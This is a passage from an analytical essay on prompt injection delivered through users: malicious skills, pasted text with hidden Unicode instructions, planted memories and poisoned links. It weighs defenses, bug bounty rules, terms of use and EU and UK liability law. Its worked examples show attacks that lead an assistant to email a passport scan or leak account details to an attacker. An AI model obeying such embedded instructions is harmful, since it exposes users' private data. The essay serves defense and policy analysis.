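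Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes skills in similar terms. A malicious skill can use the agent's files and logins "without requiring a conventional exploit", because installing the skill already gives it complete control over the agent's identity. Limiting what an assistant can access would help, as it does with other untrusted software. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages won't stop a malicious system prompt, because the model is supposed to follow system prompts.

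Unlike a computer's processor, which runs any valid program, a model can read its instructions and refuse them. The models in Zhan and colleagues' trial refused a plain instruction to gather personal details, even though it came from the system prompt. Claude Code came to reject invisible text in a skill the user had installed, through either training or a filter. Companies evidently don't think a model should always obey the assistant's builder, so they can't dismiss every malicious assistant as the user's bad choice of software.

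This reply has limits too, because the model often can't distinguish an honest builder from a malicious one by the instruction alone. A clinic's assistant has to ask about people's health, and a malicious assistant could use the same questions word for word.

The opposing argument is that users agree only to an assistant's stated purpose. Someone who opens a tic-tac-toe game has accepted the builder's authority over the game, but not over their password. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' definition of prompt injection covers hidden or deceptive instructions "outside of the stated purpose of the skill", so a builder can inject a prompt into their own skill. Liu and colleagues' data give this argument some support. In 115 of the 157 malicious skills they studied, they found functions that nobody could have inferred from the public description.

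In the other 42, they found no such function. A strict test of stated purpose would therefore miss more than a quarter of the confirmed cases, presumably including some whose descriptions disclosed what they did. The test is also weak when the stated purpose is vague. An assistant advertised as a friendly companion can ask about nearly anything, and Zhan and colleagues' sympathetic chatbot did well because its questions seemed to fit the conversation.

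A more basic objection is that showing an assistant acted against its stated purpose proves that the user was deceived, but not that anyone injected instructions. A program that pretends to do one thing and secretly does another is a Trojan horse, one of the oldest kinds of malware.

Malware is the better comparison for The Thief and for most of what researchers found on ClawHub, but that doesn't mean the users trusted the instructions. People who install a Trojan horse haven't agreed to what it does, and antivirus companies treat it as an attack even though the user installed it. Choosing an assistant gives its builder authority only over the advertised job, whether or not the assistant is called malware.

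PromptArmor's Word file is harder to classify. The user uploaded it as a skill and wanted Cowork to follow it, which makes it look like malware. But PromptArmor called the attack indirect prompt injection and noted that an ordinary document would have worked as well. If the user had uploaded the same file as a report to summarize, few people would say the user had installed anything.

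## Can an assistant tell the user's own wishes from text the user was given?

Blaming a user for pasting an attacker's instruction is harder to justify when the instruction is written in invisible characters, because the company can filter those out. But attackers can also use ordinary letters, and no filter can delete every sentence that asks for something. For visible instructions, either the model has to distinguish the user's own requests from the rest of the message, or the product has to limit the damage when the model gets this wrong.

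### Why obedience to the user can backfire

Training a model to follow the user over retrieved content protects people from hostile web pages, but it can make malicious instructions more likely to work when the user pastes them in, because they are then labeled as the user's text. How much more likely depends on whether the model also uses other clues, such as a sudden change of subject in the middle of an article.

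Tests of prompt injection usually avoid this difficulty by separating the request from the untrusted text in advance. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of how well models resist injections, divides each input into *t*, the user's legitimate request and the system instructions that apply to it, and *u*, untrusted content that the model needs for the task. The attacker can only add an instruction, *δ*, to *u*. The model has to complete the task in *t*, and nothing in *δ* can alter that task or authorize another action.

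These definitions cover both content that somebody gives directly to a model and content that an agent finds with its tools, so they include a pasted article. But someone who pastes an article into a chat box sends *t* and *u* as one piece of text, often with nothing between them. The model has to guess where *t* ends, which the researchers know because they wrote the test.

Some defenses depend on the same separation. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes tests of a defense for agents that operate a computer, and in some of them the researchers treat the user's instruction as trustworthy. That is reasonable if the payload is on a web page, but a payload that the user has pasted is part of the trusted instruction.

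### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) asks the model to infer where pasted text begins and ends, then treat it as if the user had put it in quotation marks. Quoted text has no authority by default, so an adversarial instruction would lose the authority it gained from being pasted into the user's message. OpenAI considers this especially important when the user may not have noticed the instruction, for instance in a long message, or when following it could have irreversible effects.

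Attached files have no authority by default either, so the same article's status is clear if the user uploads it but uncertain if they paste it.

A model can't simply ignore every instruction in quoted text, because users and developers sometimes want it to follow them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant receives a customer's preferences in quotation marks. The developer has told it to adapt its style to them but ignore anything that would change the substance of its answers. The customer wants a thank-you line at the end of each reply and any shipping discount they ask for. The assistant should add the line and refuse the discount.

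An assistant should treat a borrowed prompt similarly. Someone who pastes in a prompt for a writing coach wants the model to follow the prompt's rules about tone, but not a rule about forwarding email. The developer in OpenAI's example stated this limit, but people who borrow prompts rarely do.

Anthropic's guidance depends more on what the text is than on whose message contains it. *Claude's Constitution* calls documents, search results and tool results "conversational inputs", including documents that the user shares. Claude should treat instructions in them as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but it should take them into account when deciding how to help. For example, it could reasonably list the tasks in a manager's email without starting to do them.

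Claude still has to recognize that a passage is a shared document. This is easy with an attachment, but much harder with one sentence inside a long message. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. An assistant that questioned every pasted paragraph would be tiresome to use.

Written guidance doesn't guarantee the behavior it describes. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec, with another model grading the replies. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The conversations were simple, everyday ones with no attempt to trick the model, so the results show that OpenAI's models sometimes depart from the guidance even without an attack. They don't measure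 how often a model would question a pasted payload, and Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

There is some evidence about attacks in the user turn itself. TechRepublic reported a very low failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol against attacks sent directly through chat, but such attacks aren't necessarily hidden inside a genuine request. The homework experiments by Aiersilan and colleagues are closer to a user pasting in text for an ordinary task, and Grok and Gemini did much worse in them.

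### Marking pasted text

The application that runs the chat box can detect when the user pastes something or when a link has filled in a prompt, which is information the model lacks. The application could keep a record of where each piece of text came from and pass it on, as Jordà recommended for Atlas, so that the model receives the typed question and the pasted article as separate, labeled pieces.

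Researchers have tried several ways of separating instructions from data. According to *NetInjectBench* (2026), Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, while StruQ uses structured queries. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) describes a more thorough separation, for a model that judges which of two answers is better. Either answer could contain an instruction to the judge, so the researchers left only the task in the user's message and supplied each answer as the output of a pretend tool. In one version, they wrote in the tool's description that the text was untrusted and that the model should treat it only as data.

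A chat product could pass a pasted article to the model as tool output instead of as part of the user's message. Models are trained to obey tool output least, so this training would protect the user from instructions in the article. The same training makes pasting dangerous now, because it gives text in the user's message more authority.

People also paste their own words. Many write a long request in another program so they won't lose it, then copy it into the chat box. A label marking text as pasted therefore doesn't show that somebody else wrote it. If the model ignored all instructions in pasted text, it would ignore these users' requests.

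Users who borrow prompts have the same problem. A product could add a button that tells the model to follow the pasted text, but an attacker would tell victims to press it, just as an attacker can tell a victim to type "allow pasting" in a browser console. A label that marks text as pasted also becomes less accurate once the user edits the text, and it disappears if they retype it.

Marking is better suited to text from a link, because the product can detect that the user typed none of it, and few people would lose anything if the model treated it more cautiously. A link could still open a chat with an ordinary question, but the assistant would need the user's agreement before following a link's request to remember a company or search the user's email.

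Even a perfect label wouldn't stop an attacker who changes a fact instead of adding an instruction. Some defenses let untrusted content supply only an answer of a fixed type, such as a date or an email address, which keeps out whole sentences of instructions. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* includes 78 tasks in which the attacker gets around this restriction by replacing the correct value with a false one of the same type. For example, an attacker's email address passes the check because it has the required type.

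### Waiting, asking and confirming

Showing a prefilled prompt and waiting for the user to send it requires one key press, so products seem to have little reason to skip this step. It doesn't help with pasted text, because the user has already chosen to send the message.

Deleting a planted memory helps only after it has been saved, and Microsoft doubts that users who suspected something would know how to check. A product could help with both problems by asking before it saves a memory and showing the exact sentence and where it came from. If the sentence called a particular company the best source on finance, most people could tell at once that they had never said so.

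Asking the user to confirm each new memory interrupts them whenever the assistant learns something, which removes much of the convenience of having a memory. Asking only when the text came from a paste or a link would reduce the interruptions. A filter for suspicious wording would work less well. Microsoft advises users to look in copied prompts for phrases such as "remember", "always" and "from now on", but a product that blocked those phrases would also block a user's own request to always use metric units.

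Many products also ask for confirmation before an action with serious consequences, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that too many requests to confirm trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. Confirmations therefore work best when they are rare. The application should also generate them itself and show the actual recipient and file, because a manipulated model could describe a theft as a backup.

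According to The Decoder, OpenAI also recommends that users check confirmation requests carefully and give agents explicit instructions, rather than telling them to review email and do whatever is needed. In an example from OpenAI's advice, an agent with a broad request to answer the night's emails reads a malicious one and shares the user's bank statements. A narrower request makes it easier to recognize an action the user didn't ask for. This helps less when the user has pasted in the attacker's text, because the user's request and the attacker's instructions are in the same message.

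### Planning for the model to be fooled

OpenAI has argued for a different approach that doesn't depend on recognizing every attack. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that early attacks were often plain commands, such as an instruction added to a Wikipedia article. As models became better at ignoring these, attackers began writing messages that would also fool a person.

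In one example, an email looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It listed some ordinary tasks and claimed that the reader's assistant had permission to send an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee. OpenAI says that programs that screen incoming text usually miss such attacks because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

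OpenAI concludes that developers should limit what a manipulated agent can do, "even if some attacks succeed". It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software limits how much the worker can give away.

OpenAI decides where limits are needed by looking for a source and a sink. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to a stranger. OpenAI was writing about instructions in external content, but the method also suits pasted text well. If a user pastes text into an assistant that can send email, the paste is the source and the email tool is the sink. The product can put a limit between them without knowing who wrote each sentence or which message it arrived in.

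ChatGPT has one such limit, called Safe Url, which tries to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. When it detects this, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it doesn't report how often Safe Url catches the rest.

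Such limits also hinder people who really do want to send something to a new address. They do little to prevent false answers, because a pasted article can lead the assistant to recommend a bad investment without any data leaving the conversation.

For actions that can't be undone, a fixed limit still seems better than relying on the model's judgment. Even Anthropic, which generally prefers judgment to rules, thinks clear rules make most sense when mistakes would do serious harm or when not having them would encourage manipulation. Sending a private document to a stranger can meet both conditions.

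In a December 2025 warning, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called the comparison misleading. The comparison is at least a sound basis for design, because a company that expects some of its staff to be fooled will limit what each of them can do. It is a weaker reason to leave the checking to users, since they can be fooled too.

### Do people notice when an assistant deceives them?

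Confirmation requests rely on a person noticing when something is wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested a related ability with 303 people, most of whom used AI agents often. Each participant used an AI agent for three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, answering email and planning a trip. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task without telling the participants. In the recruitment task, a hidden instruction in a CV changed the ranking of the candidates. In the email task, the agent sent out private information and deleted the evidence.

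Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They assigned each person to one of three warnings:

| Warning | How it worked | Attacks noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Appeared once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder | Accompanied every reply from the agent | 20.0% |
| Alert | Stopped the user's work when the agent's output was suspicious, until the user acknowledged it | 25.0% |

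Fewer people could explain what had happened. Participants correctly described the attack 2.7% of the time with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% remembered seeing the disclaimer. People who had felt sure they could spot problems with AI noticed about as many attacks as those who hadn't.

The alert worked much better when the user could check the result easily:

| Task | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
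|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel planning | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

A person can see that a cover letter is bad by reading it, but they would have had to look up the fare themselves to discover that the travel agent had inflated one company's price. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and make the problem easy to verify.

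They also found that people who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often said they trusted the system more afterwards, apparently because the warnings made it look well protected. A vague warning could therefore make a user less careful about the next request.

The exact percentages need some caution because the paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60. The results fit the tables better. If 60 people saw the alert and did three tasks each, about 20 did each task, so 15% would be three people. Li and colleagues also count 85 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, which suggests that the lower rates are shares of tasks, not of people. In a real product, an alert can appear at the right moment only if a detector has already found the attack.

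The study's findings apply only partly to pasted text. The recruitment task is the closest match, because an employer might well paste a CV into an assistant. But most of the attacks came through the agent's search results, memory or tools, so the user had no text to inspect beforehand. The researchers also asked what people had noticed, not whether they would approve a particular action. A request to send a named file to a named address gives the user much more information than a general warning about suspicious output. The low rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often people would approve a request from a pasted payload. The difference between easy and difficult checks probably still applies, because it depends on how much work the user has to do, not on how the attack arrived.

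### A pasted itinerary

Suppose someone finds a three-day itinerary for Lisbon on a travel forum, pastes it into an assistant that can read their files and send email, and types a request for a daily plan. Between the hotel's address and a museum's opening hours, the itinerary includes a note that guests must provide identification before they arrive, with an instruction for the assistant to email the traveler's passport scan to an address that looks like the hotel's but belongs to an attacker.

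The line is visible and polite, and it sounds like part of the trip. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* includes 65 tasks with this kind of attack, where the injected text presents a harmful action as necessary for the user's own task.

Now suppose another user pastes an itinerary from their real travel agent, who needs a copy of their passport. This user types only "please take care of this" and does want the assistant to send the copy. The table shows how each measure would affect the two users.

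| Measure | The attacker's itinerary | The travel agent's itinerary |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering invisible characters | No effect, because the line is visible | No effect |
| Training the model to rank the user above retrieved content | No protection, because the line is in the user's message | The assistant sends the passport |
| Training the model to question odd instructions in pasted text | Stops the email if the model notices the line | The user may have to answer a question |
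| Marking the pasted text as data | Stops the email if the model respects the mark | Blocks the email until the user asks for it in their own words |
| Showing a prefilled prompt and waiting | No effect, because the user has already sent the message | No effect |
| Asking before saving a memory | No effect, because the attack saves nothing | No effect |
| Confirming every email | Stops the email if the user reads the request and refuses | One extra click |
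| Allowing email only to saved contacts | Stops the email, unless the attacker controls a saved contact's account | Blocks the email if the travel agent's address is new |

Confirmation looks like the best single measure. The first user asked for a daily plan, so a request to send an email should seem strange, and they can refuse it without looking anything up. The limit on recipients is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it would block many legitimate emails to hotels and airlines. A product could combine the two by asking for confirmation only when a message is going to a new address or has a private file attached, which would keep the confirmation requests rare enough for people to read them.

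The attacker can make the check harder by changing a single fact. Suppose the hotel wants a copy of the passport, and the user types a request to send it to the address in the itinerary. The attacker has replaced the hotel's address with a similar one and added no instructions. Marking the itinerary as data doesn't help, because the model is following the user's request and needs only an address from the itinerary. A confirmation would show the false address, but the user expects to send the passport and may not know the real address. People in Li and colleagues' travel task mostly failed this kind of check.

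A limit on emailing new addresses would stop this email, but it would also stop one to the hotel's real address. To send the passport safely, the user or the assistant has to get the address from somewhere the attacker can't change, such as the hotel's website or the original booking confirmation.

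## Who bears responsibility

If an attacker steals a passport scan from the traveler with the altered itinerary, the attacker is to blame. But somebody also has to make the next theft harder and pay for a new passport and any fraud committed with the old one. People use "responsible" for all of these, so two people can seem to disagree when one means who is to blame and the other means who should fix the weakness. A shop that sells a faulty lock didn't commit the burglary, but most customers would expect it to replace the lock, and some would want it to pay for part of what was stolen.

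### The people involved

The attacker is to blame in every attack delivered by a deceived user, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The victim then bears the loss unless the law or a contract shifts it to someone else.

An employer chooses which assistant its staff use and what the assistant can open, and can keep records of what happened. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a playbook in which Microsoft recommends monitoring, governance and user education. An employer that connects an assistant to its customer records also has duties to those customers, who didn't choose the assistant or paste anything into it.

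The assistant's maker controls the chat box, the model's training and most of the ways data can leave. A marketplace decides what to list and how fast to remove it. One company can do both jobs, as OpenAI does with GPTs.

The builder of a custom assistant or a shared prompt may be the attacker or another victim. For example, a programmer might copy a rules file into a team's project without knowing that it contains adversarial instructions in invisible text. The programmer may have been careless, but did not mean to pass those instructions on to every colleague.

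### Three ways to divide the burden

Google's answer to FireTail suggests that users are responsible, and TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* paraphrased it that way. Cursor itself said much the same about rules files. There is a reasonable argument for this position. Users choose where they copy text from, they decide whether to connect a mailbox, and they know better than anyone what they wanted the assistant to do. If someone else were always held responsible, some users would probably take less care.

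But holding users responsible for hidden text gives them a reason to be careful without any practical way to check for it. They can still avoid unfamiliar sources and leave their mailbox disconnected from the assistant, but then they have to give up ordinary uses of the product because its maker left out a filter.

Google doesn't hold the user solely responsible either. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* counts it as prompt injection when an attacker shares malicious content with a user "who then unintentionally references" it in a prompt. That comes close to defining a user-delivered attack. Google says Gemini may warn the user, leave out the suspicious part or refuse to use any of the content. It also advises people to be careful with links and with chats shared by strangers. So Google accepts part of the work of preventing attacks, at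 least those it can detect, which is hard to reconcile with its answer to FireTail.

Many security researchers, including Samoilenko and those at FireTail, expect the assistant's maker to fix the problem. BGR quotes Amazon security engineers who consider protective measures "fundamental components" of critical AI applications. The maker sees every message, can change the product for everyone at once, and earns money from it.

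No maker of an AI assistant can stop every deceptive message, and one that had to pay for the harm from each might remove useful features. Those who hold the maker responsible can argue that it only has to take reasonable precautions against known attacks, as car makers have to fit good brakes but don't have to pay for every collision. This seems right to me as a standard for most products, though much then depends on which precautions count as reasonable.

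The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to give it more content in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". An older American test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), looks at one party at a time. That party is careless if

B < P × L

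where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Calabresi's approach compares the parties' burdens.

If a million people each spent 30 seconds a day inspecting what they paste, they would spend over 8,300 hours a day in total and still miss tag characters. The assistant's maker can delete those characters with a line or two of code. The numbers of people and seconds are invented, but the maker's fix would take far less work under almost any plausible numbers.

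The maker isn't always the one who can prevent the harm most easily. With the false hotel address in the itinerary, the easiest precaution may be for the user to look up the real one. Deciding responsibility separately for each attack could also lead to years of argument over who could have prevented it most easily. Lawmakers can reduce that problem by setting rules for whole types of attack. The maker could be responsible for invisible characters, links that send themselves and leaks it already knows about, while users are responsible for prompts they read, understood and chose to run.

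Calabresi's test is little help in assigning blame, because being able to prevent a theft easily doesn't make someone a thief. It is more useful for deciding who should fix the product and who should pay when the attacker can't.

### Which attacks the companies will pay to hear about

Bug bounty rules show which problems a company accepts as its own, and they influence what researchers work on. They don't determine legal liability, and a company may fix a flaw without paying the person who found it.

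AI flaws fit poorly into vulnerability disclosure and bug bounty programs. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that they often involve probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. OpenAI's first bug bounty program, in 2023, excluded social engineering. It also excluded model safety issues because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechTarget.

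The rules have since become more specific. Google announced a separate AI bounty on 6 October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems that may not count as conventional security vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, covers the company's consumer assistant. Anthropic updated its general bounty policy on 7 May 2026.

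| Company | When the user has to act | When prompt injection leaks data or triggers actions | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Limits one category, lasting manipulation of an assistant, to attacks without much user interaction | Pays for changes to a victim's account or data, and for leaks the user didn't approve | Prompt injection and jailbreaks treated as content issues |
| OpenAI | Sets no limit on user action in its announcement | Pays if an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks |
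| Microsoft | Excludes flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions" | Pays according to severity | Prompt injection that affects only the attacker |
| Anthropic | Excludes social engineering | Doesn't name prompt injection in the policy's text | Jailbreaks and other issues with the model's content |

Google seems to pay for what an attack does to the victim, whatever the method, though its rules look contradictory because prompt injection is one way to cause the leaks and account changes it pays for. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists top rewards of $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* describes the category with a limit on user interaction as lasting manipulation "without significant user interaction". It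 is unclear whether a planted memory that needs one click would qualify.

Google's older rules came closer to covering hidden text. A March 2025 copy of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered prompt injections "invisible to victims" that changed the state of a victim's account or assets. If these rules still applied when Markopoulos reported his findings that September, Google could have argued that the calendar spoof changed only what Gemini told the user, which would have been a better reason than the one it gave. But the rules also covered injections into tools whose answers lead to decisions directly affecting victims, and a false meeting link arguably leads to such a decision.

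OpenAI's rule is the most helpful of the four for user-delivered attacks on agents. It refers to "attacker text" and a "victim's agent", so a pasted payload can qualify if someone else wrote it and the user is the one harmed. The requirement that an attack work at least 50% of the time makes reports easier to reproduce but is a poor measure of danger. If 10,000 people copy a prompt that works one time in ten, the attack still succeeds against about 1,000 of them. OpenAI's own example of an email that stole an employee's details worked 50% of the time, so it would only just have met the threshold.

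The rule also refers specifically to agents such as OpenAI's browser, so a leak from an ordinary chat might have to go through the company's security bounty instead. OpenAI can accept other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix.

Microsoft offers smaller bounties for prompt injection flaws that require the victim to click. In a late 2024 version of its severity scale, Microsoft rated prompt injection that steals another user's data or acts on their behalf "critical" if the victim does nothing, and "important" if the victim has to click. For a high-quality report in the category that includes prompt injection, the Copilot bounty pays up to $8,000 for a critical flaw and $4,000 for an important one. During a live hacking event, Microsoft also doubled the awards for prompt injection that stole data without any user interaction.

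Paying more for attacks that need no click makes sense because they can reach more people. But Microsoft doesn't always follow the scale. SearchLeak needed a click and still got a "critical" rating. The scale may have changed by then, or Microsoft may have used the discretion it reserves.

Microsoft doesn't define the "extensive or unlikely user actions" that exclude an attack. Clicking a link evidently isn't enough, since Microsoft fixed a flaw in Copilot that required a click. People paste text all day, but a company that wanted to reject a report could say that pasting a particular stranger's prompt is unlikely. Microsoft's severity scale also treats an attack that only influences the answer as a content issue. The promotional prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons could be classified that way, even though their effects may last for months.

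Anthropic's rules are more ambiguous. The company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers cross-site request forgery but excludes social engineering and "content issues with model prompts and responses". A link that makes Claude act on a prompt the user never approved could fit all three descriptions. Anthropic fixed the Claude Desktop link that sent its prompt automatically, so it can be more generous in practice than a strict reading of the policy might suggest.

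Anthropic's separate model safety bounty doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only jailbreaks of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen for seriously harmful content. In the May 2026 policy, Anthropic also makes users responsible for what happens after they switch on a mode that lets Claude Code edit files without asking. If other software then runs an altered file, Anthropic doesn't consider that a vulnerability in Claude Code. This is fairer than blaming someone for invisible text, because the user chose to give up a safeguard. It would be less fair if the user had followed a shared guide that recommended the mode without explaining the risk.

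For an event in early 2026, Microsoft excluded vulnerabilities in user-created Microsoft 365 Copilot agents that were insecurely designed or implemented. That exclusion is understandable when the builder was careless. But when the builder is malicious, the agent has no mistake to fix, so a researcher has to show that the platform should have stopped the agent.

The companies also differ on when researchers can warn the public. Google requires time to fix a flaw before it pays, but writes in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence". Under a July 2024 version of its rules, OpenAI asked researchers to keep details confidential until it authorized their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for written notice, though it says it supports their right to publish. These delays give a company time to protect users,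 but they make much less sense once it has decided there is nothing to fix, because users then have only the published warning to rely on.

### What users accept in the terms

The companies' terms of use generally put more responsibility on the user than their bounty rules do. OpenAI's December 2024 terms made users responsible for their "content", which included what they entered and what ChatGPT produced. Anthropic's consumer terms from the same period made users responsible for all inputs they submitted. Neither provision distinguished text the user wrote from text included in something they pasted. In its October 2025 Copilot terms, Microsoft went further and told people to use the assistant at their own risk.

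Google's general terms of May 2024 prohibited using "prompt injection" to bypass its protective measures, except in its testing programs. A person who unknowingly pastes adversarial instructions into an assistant arguably submits a prompt injection. Punishing that person for breaking the terms would be absurd, but an automated misuse-detection system may identify only the account that sent the message.

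OpenAI told users that other people had built most GPTs and that they should use only those they "know and trust". That advice is hard to follow when a marketplace shows little more than a name and the platform hides the builder's instructions. OpenAI also disclaimed responsibility for third-party services. Anthropic disclaimed liability for losses from third-party content, services and integrations, a list broad enough to include both a malicious skill and a pasted web page.

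Companies often revise these terms, and courts in many countries can refuse to enforce disclaimers that are unfair to consumers. The EU's new product liability rules also prevent manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability under them.

### Laws against the attacker

Most countries already have criminal laws that could apply. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorized, so the attacker doesn't have to type on the victim's computer. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, so an attacker might argue that only the victim's own assistant accessed the data, with the victim's permission. A court could well reject that argument, but it is more plausible than it would be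 from someone who had stolen a password.

Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a false statement can count towards fraud even if someone submits it to a system that responds without human intervention. Prosecutors still have to find the attacker and prove both dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss.

Companies that plant promotional instructions, such as the 31 in Microsoft's study, are easier to find because they want people to know their names. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against practices that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. EU law treats hiding a practice's commercial purpose as misleading when this is likely to affect what people buy. A button that offers a summary but also asks the assistant to favor the company that placed it may well be misleading under both sets of rules. The companies could reply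 that the prompt was visible in the link and that nobody has shown how often it changed a recommendation.

No published judgment or regulatory decision appears to address who is liable for a user-delivered attack. In a loosely related 2024 case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot gave a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved no attacker, and the chatbot was the airline's own, so the decision has little bearing on hidden instructions.

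The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a database entry titled *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* that classifies the Gemini case as an "AI incident". AI software generated the classification, and the OECD warns that it doesn't represent its official views, so it shouldn't be treated as a ruling. The same page labels some news articles about the case as incidents and others only as hazards.

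### New European duties for makers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet, so a hosted assistant can qualify. An injured person will generally have to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but won't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can ease the burden of proof when the technical evidence is too difficult for the claimant to obtain or explain.

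Two of its provisions are directly relevant to user-delivered attacks. A maker's liability isn't reduced because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage, but it can be reduced or eliminated if the injured person was at fault. A maker will therefore want to argue that the user was careless, and the user will want to show that nobody could have seen the payload.

Businesses can't claim under the directive, and individuals can claim only for injury, damaged property and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. If a payload made an assistant delete someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim. A leak of private messages doesn't count as destroyed data, nor does a bad investment count as damaged property, although both are among the likelier results of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. People whose data leaks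 may instead have a claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation if a company that handled the data broke that law.

It also isn't clear how the start date will apply to an assistant that was already available and is updated every few weeks. A large enough update can make an old product count as new, but courts will have to decide which updates qualify.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. They must also inform affected users. Most of the law's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

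The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and it makes no general exception for attacks in which the user takes part. A company that closes a bounty report as social engineering therefore can't safely assume that the act's reporting duty doesn't apply. But the duty depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration wouldn't trigger it. Since victims of these attacks often notice nothing, that evidence may never reach the company.

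The act's coverage of hosted assistants is less certain than the directive's. The act applies to hardware and software products, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs in order to work. An assistant's desktop or phone app, together with the servers behind it, is probably covered. An assistant that people can use only through a website probably isn't, even though attackers could send it the same payload.

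### A comparison with payment fraud

British rules on bank transfers show one way to divide losses when a criminal tricks a victim into taking part, though they don't apply to AI companies. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into authorizing a transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100, and they can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, which means much more than ordinary carelessness. They can do neither if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

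Before these rules, a bank could say that its system had worked properly and carried out the customer's instruction. This closely resembles the argument that an assistant merely followed its user's message. Britain made the firms pay even though the customer had authorised the transfer, partly to give them a reason to stop more fraud.

The comparison with bank transfers has limits. A bank transfer has a known amount and a regulated firm at each end, whereas a leaked conversation is hard to value and the server that receives it may belong to a criminal. An AI company that had to compensate users for every bad outcome would also face claims unrelated to any attack. The most useful part to borrow is the standard that users lose their protection only if they are grossly negligent.

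### Two cases

Suppose an employee at a travel agency copies a hotel description from a website, pastes it into the company's assistant and asks for a shorter version. The visible text is harmless, but the description also contains an instruction in invisible Unicode tag characters. The assistant follows it and emails a customer list to an attacker.

The attacker did wrong and should pay if anyone can find them. The employee should owe nothing, because they were doing an ordinary task with text that looked normal. The assistant's maker should filter out the hidden characters and require confirmation before the assistant sends a customer list to a new address. Researchers made this technique public in January 2024, so a maker can hardly call it unforeseeable now.

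The agency has to answer to its customers first, because it chose to give the assistant their details. It should then be able to recover most of its losses from the maker, if the contract or the law allows it. The agency should bear a larger share if it switched off the maker's confirmation step to save time. The new Product Liability Directive wouldn't help, because the agency is a business and the data leaked without being destroyed.

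Suppose someone opens a budgeting assistant that a stranger built and listed on the AI maker's own marketplace. It asks for bank statements, as expected, and gives sensible advice. Its hidden instructions also make it put account details into the address of an image on the builder's server.

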